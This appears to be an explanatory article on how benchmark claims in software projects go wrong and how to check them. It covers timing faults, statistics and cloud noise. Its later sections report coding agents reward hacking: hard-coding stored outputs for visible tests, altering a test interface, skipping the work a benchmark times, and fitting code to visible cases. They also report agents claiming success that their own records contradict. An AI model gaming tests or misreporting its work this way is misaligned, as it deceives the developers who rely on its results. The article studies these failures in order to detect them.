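# Benchmark claims in AI-assisted software projects: how wrong and fabricated results arise, why readers accept them, and how to check them

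## What a benchmark claim consists of

A benchmark is a fixed test that measures how fast a piece of software runs, how much memory or other resources it uses, or how often its answers are right. Developers use benchmarks to compare programs and to notice when a change has made their own program slower. A benchmark claim is a published statement that a piece of software reached a given speed, resource use or accuracy on a given test, such as "Starts in 40 milliseconds" or "100% on a memory test".

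Many such claims appear in public repositories, the online folders where projects keep their code and the history of every change. They are usually in the README, a text file that explains what the project does and why it is useful. The README is often the first thing a visitor sees, according to GitHub's *About the repository README file*. A number near the top therefore reaches people who may never look at the code.

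### The parts behind one line

Suppose a small project offers a library (code that other programs can use) for reading CSV files, which are plain-text tables. Its README contains the line "3x faster than library X".

The line is meaningful only if someone ran the two libraries on a workload, which is the input and the operations that a benchmark makes the software perform. Here the workload might be opening a 500-megabyte table of sales records and adding up one column. The harness is the code that runs the workload, takes the measurement and computes the score. The baseline is the older version or rival program used for comparison. Here it is library X, and its version number matters because newer versions may be faster.

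The metric is the quantity that the harness measures. Performance covers more than the running time that "faster" suggests. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) lists nine families of performance metrics, including latency (the time one task takes), throughput (the number of tasks completed per second), memory, energy and the size of the finished program. A change can improve one of these and worsen another. For example, a program that stores old results for reuse saves time but uses more memory.

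A benchmark claim should also name the machine. A library that spreads its work over many processor cores may be much faster than a competitor on a server but slower on an old laptop. Even on one machine, the time varies from run to run because the computer is always doing other things, so a benchmark needs repeated runs and a statistic to summarize them, such as the mean, the median or the fastest run. The choice of statistic can change the conclusion. Blackburn, Diwan and colleagues (2016), in *The Truth, The Whole Truth, and Nothing But the Truth*, show this with a comparison of garbage collectors, the components that reclaim memory a program no longer needs. One collector was well ahead of all the others when judged by the best of 30 runs, but it barely beat one of them when judged by the mean with its margin of error.

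The last part of a benchmark claim is a saved log of the harness's raw output, stored where other people can open it. The log links the number to a specific run and version of the code. Without it, a reader must take it on trust that a run took place.

The full version of the README line might be "Summing one column of a 500 MB sales table took a median of 1.5 seconds over 30 runs, against 4.5 seconds for library X 2.4, on the same eight-core Linux machine. The script and log are in the benchmarks folder." That is too long for a headline and can go in a linked file, but each detail has to be recorded somewhere for the short version to summarize.

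Claims about accuracy have the same parts. The workload is a set of questions or tasks, the metric is usually the share the software gets right, and the harness includes whatever determines whether an answer counts as right.

### Speed-up

The "3x" in the example is a speed-up, which compares two running times on the same workload:

speed-up = running time of the baseline ÷ running time of the new version

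With the times above, 4.5 ÷ 1.5 = 3. A result above 1 means the new version is faster, and a result below 1 means it is slower. For throughput, a larger number is better, so the division is new over old, as Martin explains in the lecture slides *Performance*.

Percentages cause more confusion than ratios. Dean Tullsen's lecture slides compare a machine that needs 12 seconds with one that needs 20. Since 20 ÷ 12 is 1.67, the quicker machine is 67% faster. It also needs 40% less time, and people call that "40% faster". Without the underlying times, a reader can't tell which calculation produced the percentage.

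A project that tests many workloads gets a speed-up for each, and authors often combine these into a geometric mean by multiplying the n speed-ups together and taking the nth root. If the invented library is nine times as fast as X on tables of numbers and exactly as fast on tables of text, the geometric mean is √(9 × 1) = 3. The README can then advertise "3x faster" although neither workload runs three times as fast. Dan Luu points out in *The benchmarkpocalypse* (2026), an essay on inflated performance claims, that such a mean gives every test the same importance, which is probably wrong for any real user.

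### Where language models come in

Benchmark claims also appear in the descriptions of pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a repository, which the project's maintainers merge (accept into the code) or reject. It puts the description, reviewers' comments, changed lines and automated test results in one place, according to GitHub's *About pull requests*. Fewer people read a number in a pull request than in a README, but those readers decide whether to merge the change.

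Coding agents now write many of these pull requests. A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code over many steps with little supervision. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes one that can study a repository, plan a change, edit the code, run the tests, update the documentation and open the pull request.

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a change that an agent called Devin proposed to Cal.com, a scheduling program. One function took about six seconds to process hundreds of date ranges. The agent replaced a nested loop, whose work grows with the square of the input, with a more efficient lookup, and reported an improvement "from ~6s to ~70ms (85x faster)". The division is correct (6 ÷ 0.07 is 85.7), but the result is more precise than the two approximate times allow. If "about 6" covers anything from 5.5 to 6.5 seconds and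 "about 70" anything from 65 to 75 milliseconds, the speed-up is somewhere between 73 and 100 times.

The agent also added a test that fails if the function takes more than two seconds, and a maintainer proposed tightening the limit to one. The test would catch a return to six seconds, but it does not establish the 85-fold speed-up, because a version that took 0.9 seconds would also pass, and that is a speed-up of less than 7. The maintainers merged the change 1.1 hours after the agent opened it, and nobody reported repeating the measurement. The claim may well be right, since removing a loop of this kind often makes code much faster on large inputs, but many of the other agents' claims that Qi and colleagues re-ran did not hold.

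Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, studied how common coding agents are by searching repositories for the traces they leave, such as configuration files and co-author lines. By their conservative estimate, 71.8% of 12,794 projects created after August 2025 showed such traces, compared with 26.5% of older projects. Of the new projects that they sorted by intensity of use, about 41% showed detectable agent involvement in more than a fifth of commits (saved changes). The sample leans towards tools for AI developers, who presumably use agents more than most, so the figure for software in general may be lower. However, the search misses agents that leave no trace.

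It matters which steps behind a benchmark claim the model performs. It may write the CSV library, the script that times the library against X, the calculation that turns the times into a ratio, and the sentence in the README. When one agent does all four in a single session, the number can end up in the README without anyone having seen the harness output. A mistake at any step then reaches the reader in the same fluent prose as a sound result.

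Peng and colleagues describe this as a transfer of decisions from developers to agents, which now choose how to assess a change and what evidence to offer for it. Only 11% of the 1,262 agent-written performance fixes that Qi and colleagues examined came with a performance test or benchmark. Time limits may be part of the reason. GitHub stops each session of its agent after 59 minutes, but Qi and colleagues cite measurements by Laaber and Leitner in which the performance suites of ten Java and Go projects took between 11 minutes and 8.75 hours to run.

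People don't report numbers much more often than agents do, though. Peng and colleagues compared 1,130 performance pull requests by agents with 1,130 by humans. Just over 80% in each group offered some evidence of a benefit, but only about half of those reported a performance figure. So only roughly two in five pull requests in each group included a number to check.

### Five faults

A benchmark result can go wrong in at least five ways between the run and the reader, and any of them can produce the claim "3x faster than library X".

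In a faulty measurement, the benchmark ran, but the harness timed the wrong thing or treated the two sides unequally. For instance, the script loaded the table from disk when it timed library X, but the table was already in memory when it timed the new library. Blackburn and colleagues give a cruder example: someone times the optimised program on a server and the unoptimised one on a laptop, then credits the optimisation with the difference.

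Tuning to the test, or overfitting, means improving the score on known test cases without a matching improvement on others. The new library might contain a shortcut for tables with exactly the twelve columns of the benchmark file, and be no faster than X on any other table. In that case the measurement is accurate, and a second person who runs the same script will also get 3.

Metric substitution occurs when someone measures one quantity and makes a claim about another. Say the new library requests memory a third as often as X does, and its author writes "3x faster". SIGPLAN, an association of programming-language researchers, similarly warns in its checklist for authors and reviewers against treating fewer cache misses (moments when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory) as an adequate substitute for the speed of the whole program. In an example from Blackburn and colleagues,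 a garbage collector improves by 10% but the program's total running time improves by only 1%, and careless wording leads the reader to believe that the 10% applies to the program.

Misattribution means reporting a real number as the result of a different run, metric or experiment. For example, the project's log does contain a speed-up of 3.0, but it comes from a comparison with library Y. When a number has moved from one column of a table to another, misattribution can look like metric substitution. But metric substitution involves treating one quantity as a proxy for another, whereas a misattributed number has only been mislabelled.

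Fabrication is reporting a number that no run produced. For example, a user asks a coding agent for a README, and the agent writes "3x faster than library X" although nobody has run the two libraries side by side.

### Honest mistakes and misleading truths

Benchmark claims can mislead without anyone lying. Blackburn and colleagues assume that everyone behaves ethically, and their framework covers the ways claims can still go beyond their evidence. Gernot Heiser, who reviews papers on computer systems, lists abuses in *Benchmarking Crimes* and acknowledges that misleading benchmarks are "just as likely incompetence" as intent. Experienced researchers make these mistakes too. SIGPLAN's *Empirical Evaluation Guidelines* reports inadequacies that recur even in papers at the field's leading conferences.

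An experiment by Luu shows how a wrong claim can arise even when the only person involved doesn't want one. Luu left an agent to build a regex engine, a program that searches text for patterns, and told it to run a published set of tests the way their author runs them. The agent reported that its engine was 1.4 times as fast as a well-known rival. Luu then discovered that the agent had altered the interface between the tests and the engine, which allowed extra optimisations. With the interface fixed, the engine was only 0.67 times as fast as the rival. Luu wrote the essay about the experiment quickly and warns that its figures may contain other errors, but the reversal is too large to be due to rounding.

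Fabrication fits the older literature less well. Blackburn and colleagues define a claim as an assertion about an evaluation that someone has already conducted, and they call it unsound when that evaluation does not support it. But when a language model supplies a number because READMEs tend to contain such numbers, no evaluation produced it. A number is fabricated if it did not come from a run. This definition does not depend on whether a model can intend to deceive, which is a hard question.

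A faulty claim can also be false, unsupported, or true but misleading. It is false if a fair run contradicts it, as when the invented library turns out to be 1.1 times as fast as X. It is unsupported if nobody can produce a run that supports it. An unsupported claim may still be true, since a fabricated "3x" could by luck match the result of a proper test. A claim is true but misleading if it holds for the test but not for what readers will take it to mean, like the factor of three that is an average of nine and one. Having seen so many benchmark claims, Luu now assumes they are "false in spirit (even if technically correct)" unless there is some reason to trust the source.

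## How a speed test measures the wrong thing

A timing script can run without errors and still print a wrong time. Most such scripts read the clock, repeat an operation many times, read the clock again, and divide the elapsed time by the number of repetitions. The result reflects whatever the computer did between the two readings, which may not be the operation named in the README.

Simon Eskildsen's GitHub repository *napkin math* contains two clear examples of speed tests that measure the wrong thing. It collects rough speeds for basic operations, such as reading a block of memory or part of a disk, so that programmers can estimate a system's performance from first principles. It dates from 2021, according to *Appendix A. Latencies for Napkin Math Calculations*, a table in an O'Reilly programming book that borrows heavily from it. The repository had about 5,400 stars, GitHub's version of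 bookmarks, when Dan Luu examined its code in *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7* (2026). Luu does not attribute the code to a language model, and faulty timing is much older than coding agents. Two of the main studies of it appeared in 2007 and 2009.

### Overlapping loads

The napkin-math table gives 20 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) as the latency of reading 64 bytes from a random place in memory. Jamie Brandon, a database programmer who was revising such figures for job interviews, expected about 100 and opened the code. In simplified form, the timed loop repeats this step:

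`read data[order[i]], then add 1 to i`

The list called `order` holds random positions, and the program prepares it before the clock starts. The processor therefore has the address of the second read before the first read finishes. Modern processors use this to overlap several reads from memory, known as loads.

Suppose that each load takes 100 ns and that the processor keeps five in flight. It gets through 1,000 loads in 200 groups of five, and each group takes 100 ns, so the whole loop takes 20,000 ns. The harness divides by 1,000 and prints 20 ns, although no load took less than 100. In general:

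apparent time per load = latency ÷ number of loads in flight

Five is only the ratio of 100 to 20. Luu did not measure how many loads overlapped on that machine, and the 100 ns is Brandon's order-of-magnitude estimate.

The error matters for programs that can't overlap their loads. Following a chain of a million records, where each record holds the address of the next, takes about 100 milliseconds at 100 ns per step, but the napkin-math figure gives an estimate of 20 milliseconds.

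To repair the loop, the programmer has to make each load depend on the one before it. Before the clock starts, the program shuffles all the positions into one long cycle and stores in each position the number of the next. The timed step then becomes:

`i = data[i]`

Now the processor can't start a load until the previous one has delivered the address. A thousand loads take 100,000 ns, an average of 100 ns each. The cycle has to pass through every position, and the data has to be much larger than the processor's caches (small, fast memories that hold recently used data). Otherwise the loop soon times loads from the cache instead of from main memory.

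Tests of this kind can also stop working when the hardware changes. Luu describes a website of processor measurements, instlatx64, that once measured memory latency by reading a large block of memory at intervals of 1,024 bytes. Newer processors have mechanisms that can stop such a regular pattern from testing only main memory, so the site switched to random positions.

The fault is visible both in the code, where the loop could compute all its addresses in advance, and in the published table. Reading 64 bytes every 20 ns is 3.2 billion bytes per second, or about 3 GiB/s, which matches the throughput column. Latency and throughput should agree like this only if the loads ran one at a time, which the loop does not enforce, so the reported "latency" is just the inverse of the throughput.

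### Disk reads that come from memory

The repository's sequential disk test flushes a 1 GiB file (about a billion bytes) to the disk, then reads it repeatedly. Only the first pass has to read from the disk, because the operating system keeps recently read parts of files in spare memory, called the page cache, and later passes read from there.

The README gives 8 GiB/s for this test. Luu found that Google's documentation for the type of rented machine that produced the figures lists a maximum of 5,000 MiB/s, or 4.9 GiB/s, for all eight attached disks together.

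Suppose, for example, that the disks deliver 5 GiB/s and memory delivers 20 GiB/s. The first pass over a 1 GiB file takes 0.2 seconds, and each later pass takes 0.05. A test that stops after one pass reports 5 GiB/s. After two passes it reports 2 ÷ 0.25 = 8 GiB/s, and after ten it reports about 15. The result depends on how many passes fit into the test, which is not obvious from the README.

On Linux, the code gives the operating system two hints that look like precautions. One tells it to expect random access, and the other, given before the test starts, tells it to drop whatever it has already cached from the file. Neither hint stops the first pass from filling the cache again. A reader who skims the source for signs of care would find these hints, but the measurement would still be wrong. A sound test reads each part of the file once or bypasses the page cache altogether.

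A throughput above the hardware's stated maximum is the clearest sign in the results that a speed test measured the wrong thing. Readers can check for this by comparing the result with the hardware's specification. In the test's source code, they can look for a loop that repeatedly accesses the same file.

The repository's random disk test has different problems. It is meant to read 8 KiB at a time, which should cover two 4 KiB pages of the file, but a stray "+ 1" in the starting points makes every read touch three. The last starting point also leaves only 4,095 bytes before the end of the file, so a read from there would fail. The test usually misses that position because it picks positions in random order and stops after five seconds. At the listed 100 microseconds per read, it makes about 50,000 reads from some two million possible positions, so roughly one run in forty would fail and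 the rest would finish without an error despite both bugs.

### Warm-up

Caching and, in some languages, compilation make later runs faster than the first. A Java program runs inside a virtual machine that translates the program's most-used functions into faster code during the run, so the first seconds are slower than the rest.

The invented CSV library's README line, "3x faster than library X", could result from the order of the tests. Suppose both libraries need one second for the task once everything is warm, and the virtual machine spends two extra seconds loading and compiling code they share. A script that times library X first gets three seconds for it, then one second for the new library in the same process. Reversing the order would make library X appear three times as fast. A first run much slower than all the others, or a winner that changes with the order, points to this fault.

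Georges, Buytaert and Eeckhout (2007), in *Statistically Rigorous Java Performance Evaluation*, test start-up and steady running separately. To measure start-up, they launch the virtual machine many times and run the task once in each launch. They discard the first launch because it loads libraries and files into memory, which makes later launches faster. To measure steady running, they repeat the task within each launch until the standard deviation of the most recent times is a small share of their mean, such as 1% or 2%. They then average those times and repeat the procedure over several launches, because the virtual machine may compile different functions each time and settle at a different speed.

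Many harnesses run a fixed number of warm-up rounds without checking whether that is enough. Qi and colleagues cite Traini and others, who ran 586 benchmarks from 30 Java systems in 2023 and found that many did not reach a steady speed within the warm-up their developers had configured. A warm-up setting in the script is therefore weak evidence that the benchmark reached a steady speed before it was timed. A plot of the times in the order they occurred is better evidence.

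### Too few runs and the choice of summary

Interrupts, thread scheduling and the timing of memory clean-up make even a warm program's times vary. In the Java benchmarks that Georges and colleagues measured, the slowest and fastest runs typically differed by about 8% for start-up and 20% for steady running.

A small example shows what this does to a modest claim. Suppose that five runs of an old version take 98, 100, 102, 104 and 106 milliseconds, and five runs of a new version take 95, 97, 99, 101 and 103. The means are 102 and 99, so the new version looks 3% faster. The usual margin of error for a mean is

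margin = t × s ÷ √n

where s is the standard deviation of the runs, n is their number, and t is a factor from a statistical table (2.78 for five runs and 95% confidence). Here s is 3.16 in both groups and the margin is 3.9. The true mean of the old version plausibly lies between 98.1 and 105.9, and that of the new one between 95.1 and 102.9. These ranges overlap so much that chance could account for the whole difference. With the same means and the same scatter, it would take about 20 runs of each version to pull the ranges apart.

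Many people report the fastest run instead. A reasonable argument for this is that interruptions mostly add time, so the fastest run should be closest to the program's undisturbed speed. But the fastest run can also be a fluke. In the earlier comparison of garbage collectors, Georges and colleagues traced one collector's lead on fastest runs to a single very good run among many unimpressive ones. Two other collectors tied on their fastest runs, even though one was reliably faster.

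Georges and colleagues tested how often common rules for summarizing repeated runs give misleading results. They compared five garbage collectors on 14 Java benchmarks, with 21 memory sizes and three machines. They judged each pair of collectors by rules such as taking the best, worst, mean or median of 3 to 30 runs, then checked the results against 95% confidence intervals from 30 runs. For start-up times, up to 16% of the comparisons were misleading because the rule showed a clear winner where the intervals overlapped. Some rules picked the wrong winner in more than 3% of cases. The mean and median did consistently better than the best or worst run, and they seemed to improve with more runs, while the best and worst did not.

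If a result is reported with neither the number of runs nor a measure of their spread, readers can't rule out this fault. Researchers used to omit these details too. Georges and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on Java performance and found that 16 did not describe their method and only four gave confidence intervals.

### Bias that more runs don't remove

Repeating a speed test reduces the effect of random variation, but it doesn't correct a set-up that favours one side every time. Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) found in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* that details nobody would think to report can bias a test in this way.

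"Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!" measured how much faster C programs run when the compiler applies its O3 set of optimisations instead of the milder O2. It first varied the link order, the order in which the build tool joins the compiled pieces of a program. For a benchmark called perlbench, it tested 33 orders, with five runs at each optimisation level. The speed-up from O3 ranged from 0.92 to 1.10. Depending on the link order, a careful researcher could therefore report that O3 makes the program 8% slower or 10% faster, and repeating the runs with the same link order would confirm either result.

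They then changed only the size of the environment, a block of text settings that Unix systems pass to every program. As they lengthened a setting the program never used, the speed-up ranged from 0.91 to 1.07. Two developers could get different results because their user names differ in length.

Memory layout causes both effects. The system places the environment next to the stack, the area where a program keeps its local variables, so a longer environment shifts every variable on the stack. Processors handle memory in fixed-size blocks, and a variable that is poorly aligned with those blocks can slow a loop down. To test this explanation, Mytkowicz and colleagues forced the stack to start at the same address regardless of the environment's size. The variation disappeared for every benchmark except perlbench, which also copies the environment into another part of its memory.

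Perlbench was unusually sensitive to link order. Across all the benchmarks, the median gap between the best and worst link order was 0.02 on one processor and 0.08 on an older one. Both processors are long obsolete, and the sizes of the effects will differ on current machines. Effects this small don't cast doubt on a threefold speed-up, but they do cast doubt on smaller ones, and the median speed-up in the research papers that Mytkowicz and colleagues surveyed was only 10%.

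This is the hardest fault to see, because the code is correct and the repeated times agree closely. The clue is a gain of a few percent from a single build on a single machine. Mytkowicz and colleagues dealt with the problem by measuring perlbench in 484 set-ups, combining 22 link orders with 22 environment sizes. The average speed-up from O3 was 1.007 ± 0.003, a gain of less than 1%.

### Rented machines

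Many projects run their benchmarks on cloud servers, where they share hardware with other customers. Laaber, Scheuner and Leitner (2019), in *Software Microbenchmarking in the Cloud. How Bad is it Really?*, tested 19 microbenchmarks (short tests of single functions) from four Java and Go projects. They rented 50 servers of each of nine types from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, plus a dedicated machine from IBM. The coefficient of variation of the results (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) ranged from 0.03% to just over 100%.

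Laaber and colleagues chose benchmarks from the very stable to the very unstable, so the width of that range is partly deliberate. The causes are more informative:

- Some tests were erratic everywhere. One took only 4.7 ns on average, and its results varied by more than 40% even on the dedicated machine, probably because tiny disturbances are large next to so short a time.
- Some were steady on one provider and erratic on another. A test of the etcd database varied by about 4% on Amazon's general-purpose servers and by 100% on Microsoft's. Tests that wrote to disk suffered in particular, and other customers on the same hardware are a likely reason.
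- Some fell into two separate clusters of times. In one such case, servers rented under the same name turned out to contain two versions of a processor with different clock speeds.

Two clusters in the raw times are a sign of mixed hardware. If the old version runs on the slower processor and the new version on the faster one, the script reports an improvement caused by the processor. Laaber and colleagues could usually detect slowdowns of less than 10% when they ran both versions on the same 20 servers in random order.

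They collected their data in 2017, and newer work suggests that results vary less in longer tests. For *When Should I Run My Application Benchmark?* (2025), Henning, Vogel and colleagues ran a benchmark of a complete data-processing system 2,366 times on Amazon's cloud over more than three months. The coefficient of variation stayed below 3.7%, and the time of day and day of the week shifted results by at most 2.5%. They conclude that it matters little when a test is run if the aim is to detect differences above 5%. Their evidence covers one application on one provider, and each run lasted minutes, whereas the microbenchmarks time operations that often last far less than a millisecond. For microbenchmarks in the cloud, *ElastiBench* (2024) still treats a change of 3% to 10% as suspect even when it is statistically significant. *AdapBench* (2026) cites differences of up to 15% for the same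 workload on Google's cloud functions, depending on when it ran.

### Small speed-ups on other machines

These problems also affect the tests that researchers use to judge coding agents. GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency are collections of tasks in which an agent has to make a real project faster. Each task comes with a workload and a reference patch, which is a change already known to speed the project up. Researchers can compare the agent's work against this patch.

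Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, tested whether the reference patches themselves still met the rule that each collection had originally used to admit its tasks. They reran all 740 patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, with Intel and AMD processors from 2019 to 2025.

| Collection | Tasks | Patch faster in all 12 replays | Patch met the original rule in all 12 | Median change in running time | Median spread between replays |
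|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.20% | 3.81 points |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% | 1.41 points |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.04% | 2.41 points |

Almost all the patches ran, and only six tasks could not produce a usable score in every replay. The low counts in the fourth column mean different things for different collections because the admission rules differ. GSO generally requires a speed-up of at least 1.2 on every selected test. Another 52 GSO patches made the program faster in all 12 replays but failed that rule at least once. SWE-Perf has a more basic problem, since fewer than half of its patches were faster every time.

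The small size of SWE-Perf's speed-ups explains this, not extra noise. Its spread was the smallest of the three, but its speed-ups were smaller than that spread. A patch that takes 0.03% off a ten-second run saves 3 milliseconds, while a spread of 1.41 points moves the result by 141 milliseconds from one replay to the next. Whether the patch appears faster or slower is then close to chance. A patch that cuts the run from ten seconds to 4.6 would still be clearly faster after a shift of several hundred milliseconds.

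The −0.03% probably understates SWE-Perf's gains somewhat, because the score counts only the improvement that a statistical test supports. The standard is also strict, since one bad replay out of 12 disqualifies a task. Still, 101 of the 138 SWE-Perf patches with usable scores had a median change within five percentage points of zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is partly due to the workloads. SWE-Perf times existing unit tests, which developers write to check that code is correct, and these tests may barely run the code that the patch speeds up. A speed-up is suspect if it is no larger than the difference between repeated runs of the same version.

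Chen and colleagues also found that the way a collection combines its results can mislead. SWE-fficiency divides an agent's speed-up on each task by that of the reference patch, raises any ratio below 0.001 to that value, and takes the harmonic mean, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1 ÷ ratio. Suppose an agent matches the reference on 497 tasks and fails completely on one. The sum is 497 + 1,000, so the score is 498 ÷ 1,497, or about 0.33, instead of 1. Something similar happened to the agent running Claude Opus 4.6, which beat the reference patch on 258 of the 498 tasks and had a median ratio of 1.006, but received an official score of 0.155.

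## How coding agents tune software to the benchmark

Even a sound speed test can mislead if someone has tuned the software to it. Developers have done this for decades, and coding agents now do it even when their instructions forbid it.

### What the loop selects

A developer who wants a faster program can give a coding agent the code, a benchmark and an instruction to raise the score. The agent then works in a loop:

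1. Edit the code.
2. Run the benchmark.
3. Keep the new version if it scores better, and otherwise return to the best one so far.
4. Use the results to choose the next edit.

Suppose the agent is working on the invented CSV library and its twelve-column benchmark file. One edit improves the parser for every table and makes the benchmark run 1.2 times as fast. Another adds the twelve-column shortcut and makes it run three times as fast. The loop favours the shortcut because step 3 compares only scores and no step tests the parser on a table with 13 columns. Shortcuts are also often easier to find than real improvements, because code for a few known inputs can skip work that general code has to do.

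Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without achieving what the score stands for. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured it on 30 tasks in which an agent writes a large program, such as a database or a C compiler, from a specification. The agent could see tests of single features. The researchers kept back a held-out set of tests that combine those features, and calculated

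gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on held-out tests

In one run of the compiler task, the loop produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The agent then ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its new version looked up each program in the table and returned the stored output. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and the loop selected it over the real compiler.

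Such blatant exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces failed when a test combined them. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. This is closer to unfinished work than to cheating, but the visible score is just as misleading.

Longer loops can make the problem worse. In an earlier study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, the same researchers had agents speed up GPU kernels (small programs that run on a graphics processor). The agents saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then measured whether the kernels sped up the training of complete AI models. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel ran faster by itself but the training did not. The gap between the success rate in isolation and the success rate in training grew from 26 percentage points after 10 steps to 58 after 100, perhaps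 because the early steps had used up most of the real improvements.

The 73.8% figure probably overstates the amount of cheating. If a kernel accounts for 2% of training time, doubling its speed shortens training by only 1%, and ordinary variation between runs can hide that. The study would count such a kernel as reward hacking even though it is faster.

Agents also differ in how often they tune software to the benchmark. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) followed a series of agents that an automated search had produced by rewriting earlier ones. Later agents hacked kernel tasks less often, although the search had not used kernel tasks to select them. The researchers could not tell which rewrites caused the change.

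### A month of work on a regex engine

*The benchmarkpocalypse* describes a longer run of such a loop. Dan Luu had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol build a regex engine called FRE and try to beat the regex crate, a widely used package for the Rust programming language, on rebar, a fairly comprehensive benchmark suite maintained by Andrew Gallant. Luu told the agent not to overfit, then left it almost unsupervised for a month. The agent took about two weeks to match the Rust crate. After another two weeks, it reported a speed-up of 1.4, the geometric mean across all the rebar tests.

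Luu then looked for tests that the agent had not been tuning to. The first few candidates were already part of rebar, and Luu did not trust a language model to write good new ones, so he settled on the benchmarks of ripgrep, a file-search tool that Gallant also maintains. On the tests that finished, FRE took ten times as long as the Rust crate. On others, its running time grew so steeply that Luu gave up waiting.

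Luu then told the agent that its work would be judged on a held-out set. FRE improved until it took 2.4 times as long as the Rust crate on the ripgrep benchmarks, and four times as long on the ones Luu considered relevant. The warning seemed to work better than the original instruction not to overfit. Luu had seen this before but had not tried enough examples to know whether it holds generally. Luu also ran no comparison without the warning, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra working time.

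Other evidence on the effect of instructions is mixed. In the kernel study, Zhao and colleagues periodically asked agents to review their own work for signs of reward hacking. The hacking rate fell from 78.5% to about 60% under two review schedules but did not fall under two others. On a second set of tasks, made up of scheduling and packing problems, a review after every improvement in the score was followed by more hacking.

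Luu discovered the altered test interface only during a minute of checking before publication. With the interface fixed, FRE took 1.5 times as long as the Rust crate on rebar, but was still twice as fast as RE2, another established engine.

The correction also showed that much of FRE's apparent overfitting came from an unfair measurement. Before the correction, FRE seemed to be 1.4 times as fast as the Rust crate on rebar and 2.4 times as slow on the held-out tests, so its relative speed fell by a factor of about 3.4 (1.4 × 2.4). After the correction, the factor was only 1.6 (2.4 ÷ 1.5).

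Luu let the agent continue for a few hours, and it reported that FRE was now 1.28 times as fast as the Rust crate. Luu checked for another minute and found several more shortcuts. One test counts the matches of the pattern `(?s)^(.*)$`, which always matches the whole text exactly once. FRE returned the correct count without reading the text, although the test was supposed to time a search. In another test, FRE searched many lines at once, although the rules required it to search line by line. With these shortcuts removed, FRE took 1.4 times as long as the Rust crate. After one more night, the agent reported a speed-up of 1.5, and Luu ended the experiment.

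This evidence comes from one project with one model, and the exact ratios are uncertain. Luu aimed to write it up in about half an hour and expects the numbers to contain more errors. The agent also kept changing the code, so each figure describes FRE only at one moment. It is more certain that both of the wins Luu checked turned into losses. The test machine can't explain those losses, because it favoured FRE, which had optimisations for that processor's special instructions.

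Luu deliberately left out safeguards to see what would happen. In another project, an AI for the board game Azul, Luu avoided overfitting without unusual effort.

### Scores on visible and held-out cases

In a larger comparison, *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) tested coding agents on 25 jobs. Each job was to build or improve another agent, meaning a program that equips a language model with tools for one recurring task. Ten jobs started from scratch, such as building an agent that translates scientific PDFs. Ten added features to an existing product. The other five were optimisation jobs, in which the coding agent had to raise a working agent's score on a public benchmark.

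The coding agents could test their work on a few visible cases, two for each building or editing job and 10 to 50 for each optimisation job, and received scores and feedback. The researchers then froze the finished program and ran it on held-out cases, six for each building or editing job and 25 to 100 for each optimisation job. A language model graded the building and editing jobs against a list of requirements, while the optimisation jobs used the benchmarks' own scoring.

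| Runs compared | Visible cases | Held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| 11 building runs that ended with a high visible score | 90 or more | 9.9 on average |
| One editing run by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 28.3 |
| Average gain in 25 optimisation runs | 13.1 points | 1.8 points |

The gaps in the first two rows have several causes. The held-out cases were designed to test requirements that were in the written instructions but not in the visible cases, so a program could fail because it was incomplete, even if it wasn't tuned to the visible cases. Among newly built agents, 270 held-out runs left a trace, and 157 of those failed basic checks, nearly all because the program crashed or ran out of time.

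The optimisation jobs give a cleaner comparison, because both sets of cases came from the same pool. Even here, some of the gap is luck, because the researchers kept whichever version scored highest on the visible cases in up to five rounds, and scores vary from run to run. When they measured the unmodified starting agents several times, the standard deviation was 4.5 to 20.8 points, depending on the benchmark.

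If five versions are equally good and their scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will seem about 12 points better than it is. Running the winner on new cases removes this advantage, because the luck that helped it win does not carry over.

Luck was one cause, but Wang and colleagues also inspected the code and found that agents had fitted their work to the visible cases in 13 of the 33 editing runs that delivered anything and in 14 of the 25 optimisation runs. On PinchBench, a collection of office and analysis tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorted requests by keyword and gave each visible category its own instructions. Its score rose by 59.4 points on the visible cases and fell by 15.1 on the held-out ones.

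The clearest example is a database-analysis agent that Qwen3.6 built. Its 2,073 lines of code never called the language model that was supposed to do the analysis. Instead, the program looked for phrases from the two visible requests and ran database queries written for them. Its average score on those requests rose from 38 to 99 and ended at 96. On the held-out requests, five of the six runs stopped after a hundredth of a second with the error "Unknown case type: None", and the sixth queried a table that didn't exist. Developers can inflate accuracy scores in much the same way by patching software to fix its failures on the test questions.

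The failure analysis also found that in 28 of the 33 editing runs that delivered something, at least one new feature was missing, never called or only partly working. In the building and optimisation jobs, agents claimed success in nine of 61 closing reports when their own records contradicted the claim. They made no such claims in the 21 reports where they admitted incomplete work or failure.

The same loop can find real improvements. On BrowseComp, which tests how well an agent finds obscure information on the web, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored zero in its first round. It traced the failure to a missing authorisation header, restored it and improved the research instructions. The finished agent scored 46 on held-out questions, compared with 18 for the starting version.

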